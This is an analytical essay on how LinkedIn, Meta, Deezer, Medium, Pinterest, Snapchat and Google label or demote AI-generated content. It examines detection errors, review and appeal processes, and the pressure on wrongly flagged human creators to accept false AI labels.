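LinkedIn has practical reasons not to demote every post that involves AI. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reported on a scan by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, of posts that users of its browser extension came across and had agreed to share. Pangram estimated that AI had written about 41% of the LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words. Originality.ai, a competitor, found more than moderate AI use in 81% of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts, according to Shibu. LinkedIn disputed the research but did not offer comparable figures. If even the lower estimate is roughly right, a ban on recommending AI-written posts would exclude much of the site's longer writing from recommendations, including posts by people who used AI to describe real experience.

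Targeting generic writing avoids that, and is arguably fairer because it targets the quality that bothers readers. But LinkedIn has described its target in several ways. In May Lorenzetti said the system looked for content that "appears to be generated by AI and lacks clear perspective" (as quoted by The Decoder), which sets two conditions. In July Srinivasan described classifiers for AI slop or low-quality content, so either would be enough. In August Corrao Clannon defined the target as content that may be polished "but lacks substance", without mentioning AI. Proof that Marta wrote her post might clear her under Lorenzetti's description but would be irrelevant under Corrao Clannon's.

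Substance is also harder to detect than style. Marta's advice on getting hives through the winter resembles the advice in many other posts, because most beekeepers agree on what works. A classifier that scores posts on new ideas could give hers a low score even though the advice is correct. It could also give a high score to a chatbot's invented story about a lost hive, because the story sounds like personal experience.

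LinkedIn authors are learning to avoid the signs of AI writing. O'Sullivan's article ends with a checklist that warns against stock openings, neat bullet points and em dashes. Srinivasan admitted to being "increasingly conscious on how to not sound like AI". Someone who posts slop can quickly follow such advice, or tell a chatbot to follow it, so the people most likely to be caught are those who write that way naturally and don't know to avoid it.

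The wording of the notice adds to the problem. LinkedIn allows AI-written posts and objects to those that lack substance, but it tells authors that their post "seems like AI". If Marta received that message, she might make her sentences less polished without adding any substance. Telling her that her advice was too general might sting, but it would be more useful, because she could add what happened to her own hives last January.

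## Meta: from mistaken AI labels to announced reach limits

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has promised to tell authors when it limits a post's reach because its systems flag the post as possibly AI-generated. LinkedIn has not promised this. Under a rule announced on 2 December 2026, Meta can stop recommending realistic AI-made images, video and audio that their creators have not labelled. A creator can recover reach by adding the label or by winning a review. A photographer whose real picture is flagged would probably recover reach faster by adding the label, even though it would be false.

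### Real photographs marked "Made with AI"

Meta's labels grew out of a dispute over a video edited without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden and his granddaughter exchanging "I Voted" stickers, edited into a loop that suggested inappropriate behaviour. The Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip did not break Meta's rule on manipulated media, because that rule concerned AI. But it recommended that Meta label misleading AI-altered media and leave them up. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the company began labelling a wider range of content in May 2024. It added a label if the user disclosed AI use or if its systems found standard AI indicators in an image file.

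The label originally read "Made with AI", and it soon appeared on real photographs. The Verge reported that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken on film 40 years earlier. He guessed that Adobe's cropping tool, or flattening the image before saving it, had triggered the label.

The mistaken labels came from metadata that editing software writes into a file. When a photographer used certain tools in Adobe Photoshop, for example to remove a speck of dust, the program recorded the use of AI. Meta's software found this record when the photographer uploaded the picture, and added the label. The record could be accurate, but Meta treated it as evidence about the whole picture. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) pointed out that a photo could get the label even if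 AI had left 99% of it untouched.

Photographers did not have to label such pictures. In June 2024 Instagram required labels only for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, according to its help page, but it still labelled images automatically if it detected AI signals.

After photographers objected, Meta conceded that labels based on these indicators had fallen short, and in July it changed the wording to "AI info". The change did not affect which images got the label, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). In September, Meta moved the label into a menu for content only edited with AI but kept it in plain view for generated content, as The Verge reported in *Facebook and Instagram are making AI labels less prominent on edited content*.

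Moving a lightly edited photograph's label into a menu was close to removing it, because people rarely interact with these labels. According to Meta, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels more than 1 trillion times over 29 days in October 2024, and users clicked on them or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly once in 17,000 views. The softer wording probably also did little to help a real photograph that Meta still classed as generated, since almost everyone who saw "AI info" on it would have scrolled on without finding out what the label meant.

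### The optional label of May and the reach limits of August

In May 2026 Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label that people who regularly post AI content could add to their accounts. It appeared on the profile and beside each post that didn't already have an "AI info" label. MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label* reported that Instagram said adding the label would not affect how its recommendation system distributed an account's content.

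An optional label does little about people who want to deceive. The Oversight Board had said in March that Meta must do more about deceptive AI content, as EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* noted. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* observed that Meta could have made the label compulsory or throttled accounts that refused it, and that Meta had not yet answered the board's recommendations on improving its detection. Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label is a step* also favoured enforcement, but asked what "regularly" meant and how much AI use makes a picture AI-generated.

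On 31 August Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and said it would limit recommendations for profiles that feature an AI-generated person but don't carry the label, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). Outlook Business' *Instagram’s New AI Rule* (2026) links the change to complaints from users who later found out that the seemingly real people they had followed were not real. Instagram said it would notify the accounts it detected. Their owners can check the Account Status page to see whether Instagram still recommends them.

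Instagram had promised in May that using the label would not reduce an account's reach. In August it attached a penalty to leaving the label off. This did not strictly break the promise, but it left accounts built around an AI-generated person with little choice about using the label.

A mistake under the August rule could be especially unpleasant. If Instagram wrongly decided that a real woman who posts heavily retouched portraits was AI-generated, her whole account would lose its eligibility for recommendation. To get it back without an appeal, she would have to announce that she is not a real person.

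### The December procedure

The rule of 2 December applies to individual posts as well as accounts, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta already required labels on realistic video and audio. It has now added photorealistic still images, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). Meta had explicitly exempted images, and in April a help page still gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of content that needed no label. Meta mislabelled still photographs in 2024, and the same kind of error can now reduce a photograph's reach.

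KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules* (2026) gives a detailed account of Meta's policy. Together with EconoTimes and Facebook's announcement, it shows how the procedure works:

1. Before a post goes up, Instagram and its companion app Edits check for signs of AI. If they find any, they show the creator a notice, which opens to reveal the signals and, in some cases, the tool that added them. The apps can also add the label automatically.
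2. Once the post is up, Meta may detect realistic AI content that needs a label and does not have one. Its detection relies on two industry metadata standards, C2PA and IPTC.
3. Meta makes the post ineligible for recommendation. On Instagram it disappears from Explore, from Reels suggestions and from the recommended posts in the feed, but the account's followers can still see it.
4. Meta notifies the creator that it has limited the post's reach.
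5. The creator can add the label or request a review. Adding the label restores eligibility, and so does a successful review.
6. If an account repeatedly posts unlabelled AI content, Meta can stop recommending the whole profile or Page.

A Facebook Page that features an AI-generated person must also carry an "AI-generated Page" label, or Facebook will stop recommending it. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that this label replaces an earlier "AI creator" label.

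The procedure is much more open than X's or LinkedIn's. Meta has published the rule and promises to notify the author and offer a review. The notice before publication is particularly useful because it can name the editing tool responsible and arrives before the post loses any audience. Readers don't learn of the flag unless Meta or the creator adds a label, so a wrongly flagged photographer who refuses to add one loses reach without a public accusation.

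It is less clear when Meta adds the label itself and when it limits a post's reach until the creator adds one. The difference matters to someone whose real picture is mistaken for AI. An automatic label would leave her post eligible for recommendation but misdescribe it to everyone, much as Meta's labels did in 2024. A restriction would hide the picture from strangers but let her decide whether to label it.

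### What is exempt, and how Meta can tell

Clearly stylised work, such as cartoons and animation, needs no label. Neither does real material with only minor AI edits, for which Meta's examples are beauty filters, background blur and colour correction. For other content, the test is whether someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo", as KBY Technologies quotes it.

That test helps separate a fake photograph from a cartoon, but it cannot clear a real photograph, since every real photograph looks like one. A photographer's case depends only on whether AI made or substantially changed the picture. If Meta uses metadata to decide this, it faces the same problem as in 2024, because metadata may show that AI was involved without showing whether the edit was minor.

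Instagram was still mislabelling images in September 2026. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), a summary of a report by The Verge, describes users who found an "AI content" label on photos they had edited with ordinary tools, such as the background remover in the design program Canva. Meanwhile, AI-generated pictures went unlabelled. It was unclear whether Meta was misreading metadata or using a detection model that flagged too many images, or whether there was some other cause. The users' reports do not show how common such errors were, but they came only three months before Meta made reduced reach a penalty for unlabelled images.

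Instagram has also introduced a "camera capture" label, which could help photographers prove that their photos are not AI-generated. For now it covers only photos and videos taken with Instagram's own camera. The photographers who objected in 2024 use separate cameras and edit their pictures on a computer, so they cannot get it. Instagram says that a post without the label is not necessarily AI-generated.

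Meta acknowledges on its policy page that it cannot label every AI-generated image, video or audio clip. Instagram has also acknowledged that it may flag posts wrongly, writing that "our systems may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Hutchinson expects that stricter enforcement could produce more false positives.

### Waiting for a review or accepting a false label

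Suppose Marta, the beekeeper, photographs a jar of honey that she hopes to sell before Christmas. She uses Canva to remove her cluttered kitchen from the background and posts the picture on Instagram. Meta wrongly concludes that AI generated the image, stops recommending it and notifies her.

| What Marta does | Reach among strangers | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the notice | None through recommendations | An unlabelled photo |
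| Adds the AI label | Eligible again | A real photo with an AI label |
| Requests a review and wins | Eligible again after the review | An unlabelled photo |
| Requests a review and loses | None through recommendations unless she adds the label | An unlabelled photo, or a real photo with an AI label |

According to KBY Technologies, Instagram says it processes most reviews quickly, and the technology site Thurrott has reported that most should finish within a few days. That is slow for a social media post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photo would have reached 1,000 strangers, 900 of them in the first three days. If the review takes three days and Instagram does not make up for the lost time, Marta reaches only 100 people even if she wins. If she instead adds the label within an hour, she might reach nearly all 1,000.

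Meta has deliberately limited the label's consequences. Instagram says that it "does not penalize content on the basis of an AI label". This is sensible for people who did use AI, since they are more likely to disclose it if disclosure does them little harm, as economic models of voluntary disclosure also assume. But it also gives Marta less reason to wait for a correct decision instead of giving in.

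The promise also covers only what Instagram does directly. Readers' reactions to the label could still lower a post's ranking, as with X's visible label. KBY Technologies is therefore too confident in concluding that a labelled picture keeps the reach it would otherwise have had. EconoTimes is more careful, reporting only that the label itself does not reduce recommendation reach.

How much the false label hurts Marta depends on what she does for a living. If she is a beekeeper, she might lose a few customers who doubt that the honey she sells is real. If she is a wedding photographer or a photojournalist, she would be telling potential clients that a machine made her work. Nikolai Savic, the cooking creator whose videos TikTok wrongly labelled, could at least say that the platform had done it. A photographer who adds the label herself confirms the accusation and will find it awkward to deny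 later.

Accepting the label also hides Meta's mistake. Meta can record an error if Marta requests a review and wins, but if she adds the label, her case looks the same as that of someone who used AI and at first forgot to disclose it. Suppose Meta wrongly restricts 100 real photos, 80 photographers add the label, and the other 20 request a review and win. Meta would count only 20 of its 100 errors. If it also used the 80 false disclosures to test or train its software, it would be teaching the software that photos like these are AI-generated.

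The account-wide penalty adds to the pressure to label. A photographer who always edits in the same program may trigger the same false detection every week. It is unclear whether a post still counts against her account if she labels it after receiving the notice, or while a review is pending. If it does, her safest course is to label every picture in advance, even those that need no label.

A photographer could also delete the metadata and post the picture again. This would probably work if the metadata caused the error, but it would remove the kind of record C2PA exists to preserve, of how she made the picture. Meta could reduce the temptation to do this by continuing to recommend a disputed post until it finished the review, at least for accounts with no previous violations. Some people who had used AI would exploit the delay, though repeated abuse would be easy to spot.

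### What Meta has not counted in public

Meta's December announcement gave no figures on how long reviews take or how often they succeed. The rule is days old, so reliable figures are unlikely to exist yet. But Meta has been labelling images automatically since 2024, and its profile rule has been in force since August. Meta could have used either to estimate how often its systems are wrong.

The most detailed figures Meta has given on its labels are counts of labelled content. In the same 29 days of October 2024, people saw labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook, more than 330 million on Instagram and about 730,000 on Threads. Meta's report gives no estimate of how many of these labels were wrong and no count of complaints or removals.

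Even if only one in a thousand of Instagram's labels had been wrong, about 330,000 pieces of content would have carried a false label in a single month. That calculation doesn't predict how many posts will lose reach under the December rule, which exempts minor edits and restricts only posts without a label. Meta has not said how many accounts it expects the rule to affect, according to KBY Technologies.

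A reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that Meta overturns, would be useful but incomplete, because many wrongly flagged photographers will never ask for a review. Like LinkedIn, Meta could learn more by testing its detector on work it knows people made, including photographs edited with common tools.

### Labelled slop keeps its reach

The December rule penalises people for not disclosing AI use, regardless of the content's quality. Someone who posts 50 dull AI-generated landscapes a day can remain eligible for recommendation by labelling them all, while a careful artist who leaves the label off one realistic image can lose recommendations for that image. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, notes that the rule also spares plainly unrealistic content, such as AI-animated dramas about quarrelling fruit. Bell (2026), in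 *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, had similarly noted that the August rule did not affect other kinds of AI slop.

This is almost the opposite of LinkedIn's policy, which accepts AI use but demotes posts that lack substance. An advantage of Meta's rule is that it depends on a factual question, which Marta can answer with her original photo and the earlier versions of the edited file. But readers who are tired of AI content will probably not see much less of it in their recommendations, though they may see more labels.

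Even that depends on enforcement, which Harrison Dupré doubts. She lists AI-generated veterans, faith healers and Viking rock singers that circulate on Meta's platforms, and reports that Meta repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos depicting the abuse of children. Meta staff had recently told The Guardian that the company's move towards automated moderation was a "mess", which Meta disputed. These examples show that Meta misses a good deal of such content, but they predate the new rule, so they cannot show how well it works.

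Meta's labelling of images from its own generator also had gaps. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested how platforms labelled the output of AI tools. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video made with OpenAI's models, but Instagram labelled images from Meta AI inconsistently, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). The IPTC maintains one of the two metadata standards Meta relies on.

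Relying on metadata also distributes the errors unfairly. A scammer who wants a fake photograph to pass as real has good reason to strip its metadata, which KBY Technologies identifies as the rule's weak spot. A photographer who openly edits a real picture and leaves its metadata intact gives Meta's software something to detect. If Meta mistakenly flags her picture, she has to wait or mislabel her work, while the scammer's picture remains eligible for recommendation.

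## Deezer, Medium, Pinterest and Snapchat: published rules on recommending AI-made work

Deezer, Medium, Pinterest and Snapchat announced in advance how they would treat AI-made work. Deezer and Snapchat do not recommend work they judge to be wholly AI-generated, Medium shows it only to the author's followers, and Pinterest labels it and lets users ask to see less of it. An author cannot tell from these public rules whether a service has mistaken her work for AI. Pinterest offers an appeal against such mistakes, which few services did before Meta began to offer reviews.

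### What 40 platforms put in writing

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the written rules of 40 popular social media platforms. They took half the platforms from an earlier study of content moderation and half from a list of the 1,000 most visited websites. Between April and June 2025, they used software to collect 2,518 policies, help pages and announcements that mentioned AI. After discarding irrelevant material, they had 431 passages from 29 platforms, which they sorted by theme.

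| What the platform's pages describe | Platforms out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Any rule on AI-generated content | 27 |
| Disclosing or labelling it | 18 |
| Labelling it automatically | 13 |
| Restricting it even if it breaks no other rule | 5 |
| Letting users see less of it | 4 |
| An appeal for human work mislabelled as AI | 2 |

Pinterest and the video site Vimeo were the two platforms that offered an appeal. Meta has since added a review for posts whose reach it limits. TikTok and YouTube told users they could not remove an automatic label themselves, and described no way to appeal one.

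The study covers what platforms wrote, which may differ from what they do. A platform might correct false labels through a general complaints form that doesn't mention AI. The software could not read some pages, and the sample did not include Deezer or Snapchat.

Only nine of the 40 platforms defined AI-generated content. TikTok included anything that AI had generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv included only work in which AI did all or most of the production. An illustrator who used AI to fill in a background would have made AI-generated content by TikTok's definition but probably not by Pixiv's. The other 31 platforms gave no definition, so she could not be sure what she had to disprove there.

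### Deezer: a tag for listeners and no recommendations

AI-generated tracks made up more than half of the new music uploaded to the streaming service Deezer at their peak in June 2026, or about 90,000 tracks a day, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). In April they had made up 44%, or 75,000 a day, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

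Deezer began detecting AI-generated tracks in January 2025. It leaves them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and since June 2025 it has tagged them for listeners. Someone who searches for a tagged track can still play it.

The detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound. These traces are usually inaudible and are rare in recorded music. Deezer says the detector is 99.8% accurate and, unlike LinkedIn, reports both error rates. The detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human-made ones.

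If people also upload about 90,000 human-made tracks a day, that false positive rate means at most nine mistakes a day, or about 3,300 a year. Nearly every flag would be correct, but with so much AI music arriving, that would be true even of a much worse detector. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 in 100 human tracks, it would make 900 mistakes a day, or almost 330,000 a year, and Deezer could still truthfully say that 99% of the tracks it flagged were AI-generated. The number of musicians harmed therefore depends heavily on the false positive rate, but Deezer's announcement does not describe the tests behind its figure or the kinds of human music they covered.

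Deezer says it reduces errors further by tagging whole albums instead of single tracks. It does not explain how, but several tracks presumably provide better evidence than one, so a single odd result need not lead Deezer to tag the album. That would not help a musician who releases one song at a time. If Deezer gets an album wrong, every song on it carries the tag.

In the announcement, the tag applies to albums, but the loss of recommendations applies to songs. If Deezer follows that wording literally, it could stop recommending one song from an album that carries no tag. If it did so by mistake, the musician would have no visible sign of it.

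AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening on Deezer. The company attributes this to excluding them from recommendations, so the low figure is weak evidence of what listeners would choose. Deezer also reports that up to 85% of these tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload music and play it with bots to collect royalties. This is a good reason to act against AI tracks in bulk, although the exclusion probably raises the fraudulent share by keeping away real listeners but not bots.

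In July 2026 Deezer went further and said it would delete AI-generated tracks used for fraud, along with any that nobody had streamed for six months. Under the second rule, a new artist could lose a song that Deezer has wrongly flagged as AI-generated. Deezer does not recommend flagged songs, and a new artist has few fans to look for them, so the wrong flag could help keep the song unplayed for long enough that Deezer can delete it.

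Deezer's announcement does not mention any notice to musicians, any appeal process or how many tags have been disputed. A musician can find a false tag by looking at her own album, but she would have to work out for herself how to get it removed. Her music might also be mislabelled elsewhere, because Deezer has licensed its detector to other music companies since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to identify AI-generated songs in its charts.

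### Medium: human review, but no appeal over pay

Medium, a site for essays and articles, promises in its AI policy "human review of any positive results" from its detection software. Gao and colleagues found no other platform that explicitly described using human reviewers to identify AI-generated content.

Plagiarism Today's *Medium Sets New Policies on AI-Generated Writing* describes the rules that took effect in May 2024. Medium has three levels of distribution:

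- "Boost", in which curators highlight selected stories
- "General", which is open to AI writing if the author discloses it
- "Network Only", which limits undisclosed AI writing to people who already follow the author or publication

A separate guideline, quoted in The Decoder's *Blogging portal Medium bans AI content*, bars stories that are "100% AI-generated" from distribution beyond the writer's personal network. Medium still had this restriction when Gao and colleagues collected its pages in 2025. Together, the rules seem to allow AI-generated writing into General distribution only if it is partly AI-generated and the author discloses this.

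These levels work badly for writers whom Medium wrongly suspects of using AI. Suppose Medium decides that AI wrote an essay by Marta, the beekeeper with the tidy prose. She has no AI use to disclose, so her essay counts as undisclosed AI writing and only her followers see it. A neighbour who disclosed that a chatbot wrote half of his essay could reach more strangers than she does.

A false confession would hurt Marta more on Medium than on Instagram, because Medium does not let authors put AI writing behind its paywall, even if they disclose it. Authors earn money from paywalled stories through Medium's Partner Program, and Marta could lose her place in it if she had paywalled her essay and Medium took it for AI writing. According to Medium's help page, "Revocation from the Partner Program is final and there are no appeals."

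The outcome then depends on the reviewers, who can catch obvious mistakes, such as a flagged story that mostly quotes an old document. But a reviewer who looks only at Marta's prose has much the same evidence as the software, and could judge better by asking for her drafts. The policy passages that Gao and colleagues quote do not mention asking writers anything, or telling them that Medium has restricted a particular story.

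Gao and colleagues regard Medium's reliance on downranking as pragmatic. Detecting AI text is unreliable, so a platform that removed everything it suspected would punish many people unjustly, while a downranked story at least stays online. That is a good argument for downranking over removal, but if Medium expects its detection to make mistakes, it also has more reason to tell writers when it downranks their stories, because they are best placed to correct those mistakes.

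### Pinterest: winning the same appeal again and again

Pinterest introduced an "AI modified" label worldwide in April 2025. It appears in the corner of an image when someone opens it in close-up. Pinterest's *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025) explains that the company reads each image's metadata and also uses classifiers, which can detect AI images even when the metadata doesn't identify them. Pinterest acknowledged that these systems were imperfect and let people appeal if they think their work has been mislabelled.

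The classifiers help catch people who strip the metadata from AI images, a loophole in Meta's rule. They can also wrongly flag drawings made without AI. 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation* (February 2026) reported on artists this had happened to. One sells illustrations on the craft marketplace Etsy and advertises them as entirely hand-drawn. Pinterest labelled a Pin of this artist's work "AI modified" although the Pin said "Hand Drawn".

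The artist appealed and Pinterest removed the label, but it then labelled the next new Pin. This had happened three times by the time of the report, and each case had taken 24 to 48 hours to resolve. The artist described being "stuck in this endless loop of appealing". Someone who posted every other day, had every Pin flagged and won every appeal could still have a false label showing almost all the time.

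Appeals to Pinterest corrected the label on each Pin but evidently did not stop the software from mislabelling the same artist's later Pins. After two or three successful appeals, Pinterest could have a person check that artist's new Pins before labelling them. Some artists might then start posting AI images, hoping the checker would trust their record, but Pinterest could stop giving those artists a human check.

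Another artist, Min Zakuga, told 404 Media that Pinterest had labelled as AI some drawings that were 10 to 13 years old, from before AI image generators existed. Zakuga called the appeal a "horribly long process" in which artists had to prove that they had not used AI, and might still lose. An upload date from that time would prove that a drawing was not AI-made, but an artist who uploaded an old drawing recently has to show when she made it.

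These reports do not show how often Pinterest makes mistakes. Pinterest's announcement does not mention notifying the artist when it adds a label, so someone with 500 Pins might have to open each one to check.

### Filters that leave the choice to users

Gao and colleagues found four platforms that let users choose to see less AI content: Pinterest, Medium, Pixiv and the art site DeviantArt. Pixiv has a setting that hides AI work from search results. Medium tells readers who see an AI story from someone they don't follow to choose "Show less" instead of reporting it, so authors avoid the kind of reports that LinkedIn collects. Medium does accept reports of AI writing behind its paywall.

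Pinterest at first planned a "see fewer" option in the menu on each Pin. In October 2025 it introduced controls for AI content in beauty, art, fashion and home decor, according to PPC Land's *Snap blocks AI-only videos from Spotlight as contributors climb 120%*. The artist Eva Toorenent told 404 Media that she had cleared most AI images from her Pinterest recommendations by rejecting them one by one, but that it took a lot of time.

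Unlike a general exclusion, a filter lets people avoid AI art without hiding it from those who like it. A filter also limits the damage from labelling mistakes. If one in five Pinterest users asked for less AI art, a human-made drawing mislabelled as AI-made would become less visible only to those users.

The users who turn on the filter may be the ones an illustrator most wants to reach, since someone who dislikes AI art is a likely customer for hand-drawn prints. Pinterest's controls probably rely on the same detection as its labels, though Pinterest has not spelled this out. If they do, a false label hides the Etsy artist's work from her best potential buyers. She would see the label if she looked, but not how many people had filtered out her work.

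Pixiv's filter has a different weakness because it depends on artists' honesty. Pixiv requires artists to label their own AI-generated work, and the filter uses only those labels. Artists who draw by hand therefore run little risk of being hidden by mistake, but users who hide AI work will still see any that artists leave unlabelled.

### Snapchat: a public exclusion with private decisions

In July 2026 Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public feed of short videos, without giving viewers a choice. People can still upload them, but Snapchat shows them only to people who already follow the creator, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*. Spotlight had more than 500 million monthly users in early 2026.

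In *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, says it wants to reward original work by real people. It allows videos that someone has enhanced or edited with Snapchat's own AI tools. Snap's written guidelines, *Recommendation Eligibility*, are more generous to those tools. AI-generated content "created within Snapchat" is eligible for recommendation, apparently even if AI made all of it. Wholly AI-generated content from other tools is at a disadvantage even if the creator discloses it.

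Snap's reason for the difference is that its own tools always add a notice that AI was used. But a creator who discloses that she used another company's tool gives viewers the same information, and Snapchat still won't recommend her video. The rule depends partly on whose software made the video, which has little to do with authenticity and favours Snap's own products.

Snap has also not said where enhancement ends and generation begins. PPC Land notes that the announcement does not specify how Snapchat treats videos edited with other companies' AI tools or videos that combine stock footage with a synthetic voice. The announcement does not name a detection method either, and Snap says only that "no detection system is perfect", so creators cannot tell what kind of mistake to expect.

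Suppose Marta films her bees in slow motion and adds a computer-generated voice. The video is not wholly AI-generated, since she filmed it herself, but Snapchat's software may classify it as wholly AI-generated because of the voice or the strangely smooth movement of the wings.

Marta would have difficulty finding out. In an explanation of its enforcement updated in September 2026, Snap promises to notify users when it removes content that breaks its Community Guidelines, the basic rules for everything on Snapchat. It doesn't mention notifying them when a video only becomes ineligible for recommendation. Snap's general appeals process may cover these decisions, but Marta would first have to suspect that Snap had made one about her video.

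Knowing the AI rule would not tell Marta much, because Snapchat has many other grounds for not recommending a video. The same guidelines exclude blurry footage, videos with missing audio and repetitive posts. Snap's *Content Recommendation Eligibility* adds that the company may decline to recommend any content because of users' feedback, the account's history or its "own editorial discretion". If an account repeatedly breaks the eligibility rules, Snap may reduce the reach of the whole account. If Snap misjudged several of Marta's videos without telling her, her later videos could lose reach too.

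Snap has people review Spotlight videos only after software has checked them and they have gained a certain number of views. A video that the software wrongly excludes will probably never get enough views for a person to review it and see the mistake.

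## Google Search: quality ratings and unannounced ranking losses

Google can lower low-quality pages in its search results without labelling them or telling their owners. It has people rate a sample of pages and uses the ratings to judge the systems that rank its results. Since January 2025 it has told the raters to give the lowest score to pages that consist mostly of copied or AI-generated material with little effort or value behind it. An owner whose page falls in the results often cannot find out whether Google treated it as spam or simply ranked other pages higher.

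### What Google tells its raters

Raters score a page's quality on a scale from Lowest to Highest, following a manual of more than 180 pages. Google once kept the manual confidential and published it after repeated leaks, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). The January 2025 edition added generative AI as a topic, Search Engine Land (2025) reported.

The 11 September edition of Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) sets two conditions for a Lowest rating. "All or almost all" of the page's main content must be "copied, paraphrased, embedded, auto or AI generated, or reposted from other sources", and it must show "little to no effort, little to no originality, and little to no added value". Google adds that using AI does not by itself determine the rating, and gives the example of original artwork made with AI and a lot of effort. Raters could therefore give a Lowest rating to a page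 that someone rewrote from Wikipedia by hand and a good rating to the AI artwork.

Google tells raters to choose Lowest if they look at several pages on a site and strongly suspect mass production without added value, even if they are unsure whether AI was involved. So Marta, the beekeeper, could not clear her website by showing her drafts. Google also tells raters that text may be paraphrased if it contains only commonly known facts or overlaps heavily with sites such as Wikipedia. Her page on getting hives through the winter may well do both. But Google accepts that paraphrasing can be valuable, for example when an expert explains a government policy in plain language, so her rating would depend on whether the rater found her explanation useful.

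Search Engine Land noted that Google was asking raters to mark down low-effort AI content while showing searchers its own AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews.

### How ratings affect rankings

Google says in the manual that no single rating can directly change a page's position. People could never rate every page on the web, so Google uses the ratings to measure how well its systems work and to collect examples of helpful and unhelpful results. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes a common test in which a rater compares the current system's results for a search with those from a proposed improvement.

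Suppose Google tests a change meant to favour original writing. Raters see fewer poor pages in the new results, and Google adopts the change. Marta's page, which no rater has opened, falls from third place to thirtieth. Nobody at Google has made a decision about her page, so there is nothing obvious to notify her of.

Google collects ratings to improve what its systems reward, so its statement about single ratings doesn't rule out a large effect in aggregate. In its guidance on AI content, Google refers site owners to the manual's sections on mass-produced and low-effort pages, but warns that the manual is not a guide to ranking. Site owners can learn from the manual what Google is looking for, but not how its systems have scored their own sites.

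### The test for scaled content abuse

Google can also treat mass-produced pages as spam. Its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against "scaled content abuse", generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. An earlier policy dealt with automatically generated text, but the new one applies whether software, people or both produced the pages.

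The examples on Google's current policy page include using AI to generate many pages without adding value, copying other sites' text and disguising it with synonyms or translation, and spreading such pages over several sites to hide how many there are. AI translation is not automatically spam, according to a June 2025 Google statement quoted by Slator, but translating large amounts of unoriginal material can break the policy.

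AI-run news sites show how the test might work. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes publishers in four countries that use AI to research, write and check stories. One American outlet, RuntimeWire, turned a transcript from the Black Hat security conference into a published story in about six minutes, ahead of WIRED and major newspapers, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Neither the speed nor the automation breaks Google's policy, and the first report of an event gives readers something they can't get elsewhere. If the same software reworded 500 stories from other outlets, those pages would add little, and Google could reasonably suspect they existed only to attract search traffic.

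The publisher's purpose is the hardest part to judge, because software has to infer it from the pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025) reported that in March 2025 Google stopped defining spam as a kind of web content and began defining it as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating search. The new definition puts more emphasis on purpose.

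The raters' manual also words the test differently from the public policy, as whether the pages mainly benefit the website's owner rather than whether they mainly manipulate rankings. Most commercial websites exist to benefit their owners, so a rater has to rely heavily on whether the pages are useful. A shop with 4,000 nearly identical product pages might be trying to help its customers and still look like a spammer.

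### Manual actions and automated losses

Google enforces its spam policies in two ways, and it tells the owner much more if a person makes the decision.

| | Manual action | Automated ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what lowers the page | A human reviewer | Spam or ranking software |
| Notice to the owner | Yes, through Search Console | No individual notice |
| Information about the problem | Type of violation and a pattern of affected pages | None specific to the site |
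| What the owner can do | Fix the problem and request a review | Make changes and wait |
| Notice to searchers | None | None |

According to the *Manual actions report* for Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, an owner must fix every affected page before requesting a review, because fixing only some does not restore any. Most reviews take several days or weeks. The pattern listed for the affected pages may cover a whole directory, such as everything under "real-estate", even if Google has penalised only some of its pages, so the owner may have to work out which ones are at fault.

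The review process suits site owners who broke Google's rules better than those who didn't. Google's *Reconsideration requests* defines a request as something the owner makes after fixing the problems that Google identified. Google says a good request explains the exact quality issue, describes the steps taken to fix it and documents the results. If a reviewer wrongly decided that Marta's 60 pages on beekeeping were scaled content abuse, she would have no real violation to describe. She could argue that Google was wrong, but it might seem safer to delete 30 good pages and call that a fix. Doing so would help make the mistake look like a correct decision, as happens when a photographer accepts a false AI label on Instagram.

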